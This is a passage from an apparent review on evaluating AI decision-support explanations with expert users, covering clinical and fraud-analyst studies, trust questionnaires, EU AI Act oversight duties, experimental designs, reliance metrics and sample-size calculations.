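Procter and colleagues also observed the meetings where specialists decide how to treat each patient. The responsible clinician summarised the history, the radiologist showed the images, and the pathologist reported on the tissue samples. The clinician then proposed the next step or discussed it with the group, and wrote the decision on a form. Nurses added details about the patient's life. An unusual result could start a debate in which anyone with relevant knowledge might have to speak.

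A six-bar chart designed for one person at a screen is poorly suited to explaining a model's advice to a team. The chart stays the same for everyone, whereas a pathologist who notices that a nurse looks puzzled can explain the result differently. A language model could answer follow-up questions, but its answers might not reflect what produced the original advice. The pathologist is also there to defend her report. If the team relies on a model, someone in the room has to be able to defend its output, or the others can't question it.

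These meetings already used the Nottingham Prognostic Index, a score that estimates a patient's outlook from factors such as tumour size and grade. Its use suggests that a formula can be part of an accountable discussion, at least when the people present know what goes into it.

Some of this fieldwork is about twenty years old. Procter and colleagues accept that the technology has changed but argue that people still have to justify their decisions to colleagues. Their argument seems right for the meetings, but the radiologists' complaints about false marks are a much weaker guide to current software.

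### When clinicians want an explanation

*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent study at an HIV clinic in South Carolina. Sixteen staff, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers, tried a prototype that rated the risk of treatment failing to control the virus. They thought aloud while looking at three invented patients, then answered a questionnaire and gave long interviews.

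One clinician said they would open the explanation only if the rating differed from their own impression of the patient. Wu and colleagues report that participants mostly wanted explanations when they disagreed with the model. This is a sensible way to save time, but clinicians who do this won't examine mistakes they share with the model. Suppose the model is wrong about 15 patients in 100, and the clinician's first impression is wrong in the same way about six of them. She might open the explanation for the other nine. For the six shared mistakes, even a perfectly faithful explanation can't help, because she never reads it. If someone later asks her to justify those decisions, she can give her own reasons, but those reasons will be mistaken.

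Nobody observed this happening. The clinician was predicting their own behaviour, and the prototype's risk ratings were illustrations, with no model running behind them.

The staff also wanted advice they could act on. One said a risk rating added nothing, because viral load already showed which patients were in trouble. Another wanted to know how much each factor contributed, so that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, the clinic could fix that first. But an attribution describes only the model's score, so the clinic couldn't use it to work out how much a bus pass would help. The clinician would be accountable for a treatment plan that depended on evidence the chart didn't contain.

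Some questions were about the data. A clinician who saw "injection drug use 2022" asked when that information had been collected, since staff may not update such details at every visit. Several clinicians wanted the model to consider housing and income, which they use themselves to judge whether a patient will keep taking the medicine. Prescribers were more likely than other staff to raise liability and the authority to decide.

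Clinicians may trust a system with only some decisions. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists were willing to use the model in low-risk situations, such as screening patients before an interview, provided that it flagged any risk of suicide. They valued explanations that resembled their own reasoning, but to trust the model they also needed continuing data on its performance, not just a single score from before its launch.

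### High ratings from uncertain users

*Trustworthy enough?*, by Sirka Kacafírková, Polak and colleagues, compared a questionnaire with interviews about the same system, a Belgian prototype for medical call operators who respond to alarms in patients' homes. The system gave a percentage for each of four options: call an ambulance, send a nurse, send an informal carer, or dismiss the alarm.

Participants' ratings of trust ranged from neutral to high, but in the group interviews they said they didn't know where the percentages came from. Operators wanted to understand how their answers to the system's questions changed its recommendation. They also said they would go by things the system couldn't detect, such as a nervous voice or laboured breathing, but would start to doubt their own skills if they reached a different conclusion from the system.

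That last remark is worrying for accountability. An operator might hear that a caller is struggling to breathe, see that the system recommends sending a nurse, and follow the recommendation without knowing why it differs from her own judgement. A questionnaire could record her deference as trust, and the developer could report it as a success.

The two sets of answers can be consistent. People may trust a system because its developers seem competent, or because its advice looked reasonable in the demonstration, and still be unable to say why it recommended an ambulance. A general question about trust doesn't distinguish between trusting the system and understanding its recommendation. Some participants, who were members of an ethics board, complained that the scale was too generic.

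The overall ratings also hid differences between groups. The two sessions had seven and six places, of which only three went to call operators, three to home nurses and seven to ethics board members. The nurses gave higher ratings than the operators, and the board members gave lower ones.

The interviews are not necessarily better evidence than the questionnaire ratings. A researcher who spends a session asking about explanations may encourage people to ask for more of them, and members of a group can echo each other. Participants filled in the questionnaire at the end of each session, after discussing their doubts, so their ratings are hard to dismiss as first impressions.

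The HIV clinic's questionnaire had a similar problem. Staff gave the prototype 4.69 out of 5 for being easy to learn, but 3.63 for working the way they wanted. Trust averaged 3.96, and Wu and colleagues note that some people who gave high ratings for it offered no detailed reason.

A questionnaire can show that people dislike a system or find it hard to use. To find out whether operators understand the system, researchers would do better to ask them why it recommended sending an ambulance and what would have changed its recommendation, then check their answers.

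### Small studies and records of use

A single interview can establish that a problem exists. If one clinician can't tell how old a piece of data is, the developer has something to fix. The absence of complaints is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. Even with a random sample, a problem that none of 16 clinicians mentions could affect up to about 17 percent of clinicians, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. For three call operators, the figure is 63 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because researchers recruit whoever is available, often in one place. Transport, for example, may be a much bigger problem for patients in South Carolina than in a city with good buses.

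Interviews also depend on what people remember or are willing to admit, a problem that automatic records of use avoid. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied a language-model decision aid at Penda Health's private clinics in Kenya. They analysed the system's data on every consultation over eight months of 2024 and collected accounts from 42 staff.

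Usage records and interviews can help to interpret each other. Suppose clinicians opened the advice in 60 percent of consultations in the first month and 30 percent in the last. They might have stopped finding it useful, or learned to predict it. If use fell mainly towards the end of each day, tiredness or long queues would be more likely causes. Records could reveal that pattern, and interviews would help to explain it. Records also can't show whether a clinician read the advice she opened, or whether she could have defended her decision without it.

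*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. Such a trial can show whether access to the system changes care, but it also needs records of use. If care didn't improve, the advice might have been poor, or the clinicians might not have opened it.

Sometimes the advice doesn't reach the expert. *Bridging the Gap*, a review of attempts to introduce AI decision support, describes a pilot in a Canadian emergency department where patients answered questions on a tablet. The software didn't connect properly with the hospital's other systems, so staff had to print its output and hand it to the doctors, which they didn't always do. Good advice would have scored just as well on a benchmark even if no doctor saw it.

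Other systems have worked well in use. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, another review, found a clear difference between AI that was part of the workflow and AI that only issued passive alerts. It cites an American study of 6,848 pneumonia patients in which decision support was associated with a 38 percent reduction in deaths within 30 days. In another study it cites, prompts from a predictive model raised the share of patients with a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4 to 13.5 percent.

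Benchmarks have some value as a guide to such results. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reports that systems performed worse in prospective tests at several sites than on past data, but still reduced deaths among high-risk patients. However, only eight of the 20 studies in that review took place in live or prospective settings, and most of those eight involved a single centre.

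### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Most of the duties relevant here cover only "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as assessing job applicants, and AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. The list would probably cover the Belgian call system, because it includes the dispatch of emergency medical help. It probably would not cover the retailer's fraud model, because the entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

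| Article | Main requirement | Evidence it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly | Instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures | How to show that users can interpret the output |
| 14 | Providers must design a system so that people can oversee it, stay alert to overreliance, and override or stop it | Oversight measures, which the provider builds in or identifies for the deployer | How much wrong advice people should catch |
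| 26 | Deployers must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Automatic logs, which deployers must usually keep for at least six months | How to test competence, or whether the authority is real |
| 86 | Deployers must give affected people, on request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No particular form of evidence | How to tell whether the explanation is clear to the person who receives it |

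A benchmark score can satisfy part of Article 13, which requires accuracy figures and the metrics behind them. But none of these four articles requires a trial with users or sets a minimum level of understanding. A provider could supply accurate figures and thorough instructions without knowing whether an operator can interpret "70 percent ambulance". Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps.

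Article 86 is about the decision more than the inner workings of the model. A bank that refuses a loan might have to say that its software rated the applicant a high risk, that an employee reviewed the rating, and that the applicant's existing debts were the main reason. An attribution chart could help the bank write this, but it wouldn't describe the employee's part. The right to an explanation covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to most of the listed uses but not to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, so a patient might have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a diagnosis.

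An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The start date of Article 86 is less clear because the article is in a different chapter from the other three, but it depends on the same list and will probably have little effect before December 2027.

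*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for language models covering 122 studies, concludes that writers often call for human oversight without saying who should review the output, what evidence they should use, or what authority they should have to overrule it. The review also found no shared measures of accountability. It still gives the original date of 2 August 2026, but its main findings don't depend on that date.

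### Questions an observer could answer

Accountability may not have an agreed measure, but much of it is visible to someone who visits the workplace and examines its records.

| Question | What an observer could check |
|---|---|
| Who decided? | Whether the staff involved all name the same person |
| On what information? | What the screen showed at the time, including the version of the model and the dates of the data |
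| Could she refuse the advice? | How often people reject it, how long they have, and what happens to them afterwards |
| Can a reviewer reconstruct the decision? | Whether someone who wasn't there can find the reasons in the record |
| Who answers for a mistake? | Who had to explain past mistakes, to whom, and with what consequences |

The first question, who made the decision, can be difficult to answer when several people contribute. In the cancer meetings, the responsible clinician recorded the decision, but it could depend on a pathologist's report and a nurse's objection. If the clinician and the team each say the other decided, the hospital should resolve that disagreement before adding a model.

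The information on the screen can change even when the decision-maker stays the same because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, providers update models after release and deployers alter the instructions and documents their systems use. A log that records only "model recommended refusal" may therefore be useless six months later, because nobody can recover which model made the recommendation or what instructions and documents it was using.

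A person may have the right to refuse advice but no realistic chance to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. In the study's workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. All the participants could have changed a mark, but their signatures would have been weak evidence that the marks were right.

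The rejection rate is also ambiguous. If analysts reject 2 percent of a model's recommendations, the model may be very good, or their manager may question every rejection but no approvals. An observer can tell which by looking at cases where the advice later proved wrong and asking what happened to the last person who overruled the model.

To test the record, a hospital could give a reviewer 20 old cases and ask her to work out from the files what the system advised, what the doctor did and why. The hospital could then compare her answers with the doctors' own accounts, although doctors may remember their reasons as better than they were. Software can check whether each file contains a model version and a written reason, which would be a useful benchmark of completeness, but a reader has to judge whether the reason explains the decision or just says "clinical judgement" every time.

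In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, emergency doctors wanted a diagnostic aid to draw on the patient's record but insisted on keeping its suggestions out of that record. They may have had good reason, since a later reader could mistake a long list of possible diagnoses for the doctor's own opinion. But if the advice isn't recorded anywhere, a reviewer can't tell whether the doctor overlooked a correct suggestion or followed a bad one. A separate log could preserve the advice without mixing it into the doctor's notes.

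The last question is best asked about past mistakes. The retailer could pick ten honest customers it refused and trace each complaint through the company. If an analyst had to explain every refusal but nobody questioned the people who chose the model or set its thresholds, only the person with the least control over the system would be held accountable. If the complaints went unread, no one would be.

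## Designing an evaluation with experts and realistic decisions

To find out whether an explanation helps experts, someone has to watch experts use it. Amarasinghe and colleagues built their fraud study around four requirements, which also work as a plan for other professions:

- a real task, with a measure of success that reflects what the organisation wants from it
- real data from the place where people will use the system, including its gaps and oddities
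- real users, who know enough to question an explanation and whose normal performance is the baseline the system has to beat
- sound inference, meaning enough data, the right comparisons and an honest account of the uncertainty

A study can do well on the first three and still not show whether the explanation helps. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge the risk of low blood oxygen. The results suggested that a prediction with a Shapley explanation could improve their decisions. But the experiment compared this only with anaesthetists who had neither, so the prediction alone may have accounted for the improvement.

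### Writing down the claim

The claim that "the chart makes the model explainable" is too vague to test. The retailer could instead claim that adding the six-bar chart to the risk score will reduce the money its analysts lose through wrong decisions, without making them worse at noticing when the score is misleading. This claim specifies the user, the decision and the comparison, but the retailer still needs to set a number for the smallest improvement worth having. If the chart adds ten seconds to each of 100,000 reviews a year, analysts will spend about 278 more hours on reviews, and the retailer can work out how much fraud the chart would have to prevent to cover their pay for that time.

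The people who will use the system, answer for it or be affected by it should help write the claim that the evaluation will test. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to do this before anyone chooses a method. A team interviews these people and turns their worries into defined concepts with observable signs. The team records the concepts in a document called a Context Brief, along with what it can learn from the system's output alone and what it has to observe in the workplace. In the paper's example, a rail operator wants software to rank applicants for control-room jobs. One worry, which the team lists under accountability, is that the tool might shift liability to frontline workers. Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process but don't test whether it leads to better evaluations.

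The claim should also specify what a user is supposed to do with the explanation. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined decisions made with an AI system. They catalogued 60 actions that depended on 12 kinds of information. These included actions within the system, such as opening a patient's record, actions outside it, such as calling a pharmacist, and changes of belief.

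A developer could use the catalogue to predict, for instance, that a long red bar beside the address distance will prompt the analyst to check what kind of building the parcel is going to. If she never checks, the chart isn't working as intended, even if she likes it. The catalogue can't replace this test, because the participants were describing what they would do with a mock screen.

### Four versions of the screen

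The experiment needs the three conditions that separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction, plus a fourth with a dummy explanation.

| What the expert sees | What the condition is for |
|---|---|
| The case alone | Shows how well experts do without the system |
| The case and the prediction | Compared with the case alone, shows the effect of the prediction |
| The case, the prediction and the explanation | Compared with the prediction, shows what the explanation adds |
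| The case, the prediction and a dummy explanation | Compared with the real explanation, shows whether its content matters |

The fraud analysts lost about as much money with nonsensical charts as with real ones, but they could tell that something was wrong with the nonsensical ones, so a fake chart that looks normal would be a stricter control. The software could show the right facts about a purchase but take the lengths and colours of the bars from another purchase with a similar score. Because this deliberately misleads people, researchers should do it only with past cases, get approval from an ethics board and tell participants afterwards.

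The screens should otherwise match. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to use AI or not, recommends giving the control group the same layout with the AI features disabled. If the single window that one of the retailer's analysts wanted appeared only in the version with explanations, researchers would attribute the benefit of less scrolling to the explanations.

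Each expert can work in all four conditions, in random order to even out the effect of practice. Each case should also appear in different conditions for different experts, in case some batches are easier. However, experts can carry what they learn in one condition into the next. An analyst who learns from the charts in week one that the model rates new accounts as riskier may read a score shown alone differently in week two. If researchers expect a lot of this carryover, it would be better to keep each person or team in one condition, but they will need many more people.

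Participants may also get help they aren't supposed to have, as when a doctor in the group without AI asks a chatbot on her phone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking what people actually use, while keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis. Dropping the doctors who broke the rules could bias the comparison, since they may have been the ones who found the cases hardest.

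People also need time to learn, so Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving them a training period in each condition, then a performance review, and counting only the decisions they make afterwards.

### Cases that include wrong advice

The evaluation should use recent cases in their usual proportions and give the experts all the options they normally have, such as escalating a purchase or ordering a test. Establishing the correct answers may take extra work. A retailer often can't tell whether an order it refused was honest, because a thief and an honest customer may both go elsewhere. Senior analysts could investigate a sample of these orders without seeing the model's score.

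A trial could also reproduce normal working conditions, including the usual queue and targets and at least one busy period. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers change the analysts' goals depending on the client and the season, so they may have to work faster around Black Friday. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than the job because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available.

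Wrong advice should be about as common in the evaluation as it is at work, but that may leave too few wrong predictions to estimate precisely how often experts reject them. Suppose 30 clinicians judge 20 cases each, divided equally among the four conditions, and the system is wrong in 10 percent of cases. Each condition then has 150 judgements, only 15 of them involving a wrong prediction. If clinicians reject the wrong prediction in nine of those 15, the rejection rate is 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way.

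If half of the predictions were wrong, the figures would be more precise, but they would describe clinicians who had learned to distrust the system. A reasonable compromise is to run the main experiment at the true error rate, then add a second set of cases with more errors and report the two results separately. The errors should be ones the system actually made, since invented mistakes can be too obvious. They should also include any that cluster in one group, such as students in September.

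### Two rates for appropriate reliance

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers can record an expert's answer before and after she sees the advice. Two rates matter:

correction rate = (times she switches to the right advice) / (cases where she was first wrong and the system was right)

resistance rate = (times she keeps her right answer) / (cases where she was first right and the system was wrong)

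Suppose an expert is first wrong and the system right in 100 cases, and the reverse is true in 50.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the right advice (100 cases) | 60 | 80 |
| Kept her right answer (50 cases) | 30 | 20 |
| Correct in the end (150 cases) | 90 | 100 |

Explanations raise her accuracy in these cases from 60 to 67 percent. But her resistance rate falls from 60 to 40 percent, so she catches a third fewer of the system's errors. Researchers who reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped her, and their readers would not learn that she had missed more of the system's errors.

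The table also shows why her accuracy improved. Without explanations, she switched to the system's answer in 60 of the 100 cases where it was right and 20 of the 50 where it was wrong. With explanations, those figures rose to 80 and 30. Both shares rose by 20 percentage points, so the explanations made her more willing to agree but no better at telling good advice from bad. Her accuracy improved only because the system was right more often than she was when they disagreed. If explanations changed the behaviour of a more knowledgeable expert in the same way, and she was right in 100 of the 150 disagreements, she would make ten fewer correct decisions.

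Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. She gains 20 correct decisions and loses 10. If following a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much harm as ignoring a right one, the explanations do harm overall, despite the higher accuracy.

Asking experts for their own answer before they see the advice can change how they use it, so a study that does this could make them seem more vigilant than they are in a workplace that doesn't. Researchers can check for this by leaving out the question in part of the experiment and comparing separate groups. For example, if experts working alone get 70 percent of a set of cases right, and experts who see wrong advice on the same cases get 45 percent right, the advice has lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points.

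The rates work poorly for some systems. The retailer's model gives a score, so researchers first have to decide which scores count as advice to refuse. In the fraud study, missing a fraud costs three times the value of the order and refusing an honest buyer costs 0.8 times, so refusing makes sense once the chance of fraud is above about 21 percent. Many purchases just above that line will be honest, even if the model estimates the chances perfectly. Calling the advice to refuse them "wrong" would be misleading, so for a system like this the money lost is a better main outcome than either rate.

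### Measuring understanding and justification

A trial can measure many outcomes, but the researchers should choose the main one before they see the results. If they test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent level and the explanation affects none of them, at least one will still look significant about 40 percent of the time.

Experts' opinions are a poor main outcome for an evaluation. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers used a language model when deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers viewed the notes written with its help more favourably, but they became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

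Researchers should measure understanding separately from decision quality, because an expert can make good decisions with a system she doesn't understand. They could ask the analyst whether the score would fall below 500 if the two addresses matched, then run the model to check her answer. They should ask the same questions in every condition, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did with their questions about confidence and the quality of the information. The earlier fraud study had questions only for the explanations, so there was nothing to compare the answers with.

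An evaluation can test part of accountability in a similar way. The analyst writes a short reason for each decision. A supervisor who doesn't know which screen the analyst saw then uses that reason to try to work out what she did and whether the evidence supports her decision. Two supervisors should mark some of the same cases, since their verdicts mean little if they rarely agree. This tests whether the explanation helps the analyst account for her decisions, but only observation at work can show whether anyone at the company will ask her to.

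Interviews can help explain the numbers, especially if they concern particular decisions. An interviewer could show the analyst three purchases where she followed a misleading score and ask what she looked at. The interviews should come after the experiment, so they don't change how people use the explanations.

### How many experts are enough

Thirty clinicians who judge 20 cases each produce 600 judgements, but these contain less information than single judgements from 600 clinicians. A cautious doctor tends to be cautious in all 20 of her cases, so her twentieth answer is partly predictable from the first 19. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

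design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per person, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. If ρ is 0, the clinicians are interchangeable, and if it is 1, each clinician gets the same result every time. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 600 judgements give about 207 effective observations (600 / 2.9). If the clinicians are right 75 percent of the time, the margin of error is about 6 points instead of the 3.5 that 600 independent judgements would give.

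More cases per person help less than more people.

| Clinicians | Cases each | Judgements | Effective observations (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 207 |
| 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 245 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 316 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 414 |

The effective number of cases can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ, however many cases each person judges. With three fraud analysts and a ρ of 0.1, the limit is 30, even if they review purchases for a year.

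This calculation applies to an average across experts or a comparison between separate groups. It is too pessimistic when the same people work with and without explanations, because a cautious doctor is cautious in both conditions, so much of the difference between doctors cancels out. But if explanations help some people and confuse others, as they seemed to do with the sonographers, three experts are still a very small sample for judging how the profession would respond. The retailer's case is unusual because all of its analysts took part. Its results describe its current analysts fairly well, but are a less reliable guide to future hires or analysts elsewhere.

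Judgements can also cluster by case. If all 30 clinicians judge the same 20 patients, one unusual patient affects 30 judgements, so it is better to draw different cases for different clinicians.

Researchers also have to decide how strong the evidence should be. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.10. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effect of AI, because early mistakes can mislead a young field. The stricter threshold requires more participants. An experiment with two separate groups needs about 130 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fairly small effect (0.35 standard deviations) at the usual threshold of 0.05, and about 220 in each at 0.005.

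Few hospitals could recruit so many doctors, but a hospital choosing between two screens can decide with less certainty than a scientific discovery requires. It needs an estimate with its margin of error, which the guidelines also call for. An interval from −1 to +9 points might justify trying an inexpensive explanation in one department. Reporting the result only as "not significant" would hide that possibility.

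Testing whether explanations help novices more than veterans requires even more data because it compares two effects. The guidelines estimate that such a test takes about four times the sample. The same problem arises when researchers ask whether an explanation has a different effect when the advice is right than when it is wrong, which is central to appropriate reliance. Researchers will be able to answer that question only roughly in most trials with experts.

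### When reliance is the wrong measure

A careful experiment can still measure something that matters little to patients. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that medical studies depend too much on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. These measures suit decisions where the doctor and the AI answer the same question and the doctor accepts or rejects the AI's answer, but much clinical work isn't like that.

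Suppose the system wrongly suggests pneumonia. The doctor has doubts, enters pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis, and orders a scan that reveals a blood clot. An experiment that ended with the diagnosis would record overreliance, although the wrong advice led to a useful test. A doctor can also follow part of a recommendation, such as by accepting the suggested fluids but not the drug, which a yes-or-no measure cannot record. Conversely, advice that does well in an experiment can arrive too late in practice, after the doctor has placed her order.

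Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that people use explanations for purposes that have little to do with making the decision. Clinicians may use them to talk to patients or to justify a choice to colleagues. An experiment that recorded only diagnoses would miss these uses. For accountability, one of the main purposes of an explanation is to help someone justify a decision, so an evaluation should measure this separately.

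They propose instead deciding which behaviour matters and then building the most realistic setting in which to observe it. A radiologist would write her diagnosis in free text, as she does for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Researchers could also simulate conversations with patients or within a care team, and measure the clinician's later tasks and final goals. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend trying working systems with clinicians early. When they did this in intensive care, the AI's treatment recommendations mostly did not match what clinicians expected, and the researchers moved on to other ways of helping.

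They don't propose abandoning the usual measures, and they offer no trial showing that their own measures better predict benefits to patients. Realism also makes an evaluation harder to run. Experts have to mark free text, and a patient's recovery depends on so many things besides a chart that a trial may need thousands of patients to detect the chart's effect. A developer looking for any form of value could keep looking until it found one, which is a good reason to name the expected benefits in advance.

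The reliance rates can still help explain a result. If patients do no better with the system, a low correction rate suggests that doctors ignored good advice, while a low resistance rate suggests that they followed bad advice. In the pneumonia example, researchers could record both the diagnosis and the scan, and measure the burden of scans that find nothing. A doctor who orders a scan every time the system makes her uneasy would catch its errors, but she would also send patients for scans they don't need.

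Sivaraman and colleagues also warn against assuming that results for a system in one role apply to another. A system that helps as a second opinion may not help as an alarm, even if the model and the explanation are the same.

### Paying for it in stages

Experiments with people are slow and can be expensive. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who rated lack of time as the greatest barrier to such work, followed by lack of funding and participants. In separate interviews, one researcher said they had been unable to run a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, and another said computational work cost under $1,000 per paper.

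That contrast exaggerates the cost of a trial like the retailer's, because the $300,000 study used methods from neuroscience. Based on the average review times in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, all 3,500 decisions took about 61 hours, counting ten minutes for each escalation. Preparation, analysis and interviews would add to this, but a large retailer can afford it. Finding more analysts would be harder, since all of the retailer's analysts took part. Several retailers with similar systems could share the work if they also shared their cases and measured success in the same way.

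If cost is an obstacle, the buyer can save the experts for the questions only they can answer. Raman and colleagues propose a staged evaluation of this kind for language models in healthcare. It starts with a benchmark and a "BenchmarkCard", a short document that states who wrote the test cases, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the test treats the system's output as the final decision, and what it measures. The buyer compares each answer with its own workplace. It then collects a small amount of data to check the differences that can be settled that way, such as whether patients describe their symptoms as the test cases do. Experiments with people come last and test only assumptions that could make a large difference and that earlier research hasn't settled.

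For expert decision support, the stages might look like this:

1. Run every candidate system on the buyer's own past cases, and reject those with poor accuracy or unfaithful explanations.
2. Ask a few experts to use the remaining systems on past cases, and fix confusing labels, missing data and unworkable delays.
3. Test one or two systems in the full experiment with four conditions.
4. Introduce the best one gradually, with someone checking a sample of decisions.

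Suppose a buyer has ten candidate systems, computed tests cost $1,000 per system and a full trial costs $40,000. Trials of all ten would cost $400,000, while screening them with the tests and trying two would cost $90,000, plus a little for the second stage. But screening could reject the system that would have helped experts most. The buyer can reduce that risk by using benchmarks to set a minimum standard, not to rank the systems that meet it. If five pass, a day with three analysts would probably be a better guide to which two to try than a small difference in faithfulness.

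Raman and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by arguing that a few samples are enough to check how a benchmark differs from real use, and that the expense is upfront and limited. This is plausible for comparing patients' messages with doctors' descriptions, but too optimistic for measuring how often experts catch errors, because 15 cases leave a margin of error of 25 points. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated BenchmarkCards.

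### How long a result lasts

If a trial takes nine months and the vendor updates its model every three months, the results may describe a version that is three updates old. An interviewee in Bo and colleagues' study doubted that researchers could always test frequently updated models with people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version for the length of a study and treating the findings as evidence about that configuration, but acknowledges that experiments can't keep pace with AI development. Disappointing results also become outdated, so a hospital shouldn't reject a new system only because an old one failed to help.

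Some findings from a trial stay valid longer than others. If analysts misread a label, they will probably keep misreading it until someone changes the label, even if the model changes. Figures for how often experts catch errors go out of date sooner, because a new version of the model makes different errors.

A computed test can show how much has changed. The retailer could run 10,000 past purchases through the old and new versions and find, say, that the advice differs in 300. If the new version corrects 250 old errors and makes 50 new ones, it is more accurate, but analysts who have learned where the old version fails have no experience with the new errors. Before the new version goes live, the retailer could ask them to review a sample of the 300 purchases mixed with ordinary ones, which takes an afternoon instead of nine months.

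This shortcut works only if the explanations stay much the same. An update to a language model could leave its recommendations unchanged but make its written reasons more persuasive, and comparing the recommendations wouldn't reveal that. A buyer should therefore decide in advance which changes require a new test with experts. Good candidates include a new style of explanation, a redesigned screen or a new group of users. The buyer also needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates, or it won't know when to test.

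Organisations that expect frequent changes could run a small trial continuously. If 30 clinicians each reviewed five past cases a month, the hospital would collect 150 judgements a month, using the same questions and marking rules each time. It would have to keep replacing the cases because clinicians would remember them. One month's sample would be too small to detect subtle changes, but several months together could show whether clinicians were catching fewer errors over time, which a single trial can't show.

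### What current guidance asks for

Several guides cover parts of this design at different stages of a system's life. DECIDE-AI, the best known for early tests in clinics, is a guideline for reporting small studies of AI decision support. According to Evans, Bryant and colleagues in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, it requires researchers to report who the users were and how the AI contributed to their decisions. It also recommends choosing participants who represent typical users, testing usability by established standards, and studying how people learn to use the system.

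Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare today's tests to clinical trials and argue that AI also needs longer-term monitoring, similar to that of medicines after approval. They describe FRAME, a forum they help organise, which plans large trials and shared measures of how people adapt to AI or work around it. Its test environment would use remote panels and stand-in tasks for risky decisions, so it wouldn't replace a trial with doctors or fraud analysts.

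| Guidance | When it applies | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context specification (Holmes and colleagues) | Before anyone chooses a method | Definitions of what users and affected people want measured | The experiment itself |
| DECIDE-AI | First small studies in clinics | Details of the users and how they worked with the system | Whether clinical experts helped to design the study |
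| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Randomised trials | A main outcome chosen in advance, matching screens, a fixed model version, interviews | Whether following it improves studies, which nobody has tested |
| FRAME (Schwartz and Waters) | Large trials and long-term use | Comparable evidence from many workplaces | How experts perform on risky decisions |

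Reporting guidelines cover what researchers should disclose, so a badly designed study can still satisfy them. Evans and colleagues note that researchers can end up using these guidelines as instructions when no others exist, so their omissions matter. In their review of 32 frameworks for clinical decision support, with searches up to September 2024, nine frameworks made no recommendations about involving healthcare practitioners, and five of those nine were reporting guidelines. Some frameworks suggested asking clinicians for expert advice, but none of the reporting guidelines required it.

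Evans and colleagues distinguish between clinicians as users and clinicians as experts. A doctor consulted as a user can tell the developer that a chart is hard to read, while one consulted as an expert can say that the model is predicting the wrong thing, or that a case in the trial would never occur on her ward. None of the frameworks included a role for practitioners in preparing the data or in monitoring the system after its release. At the HIV clinic in South Carolina, a clinician asked how old the information about a patient's drug use was. If someone had asked that during data preparation, the developers could have put the date on the screen before the trial began.
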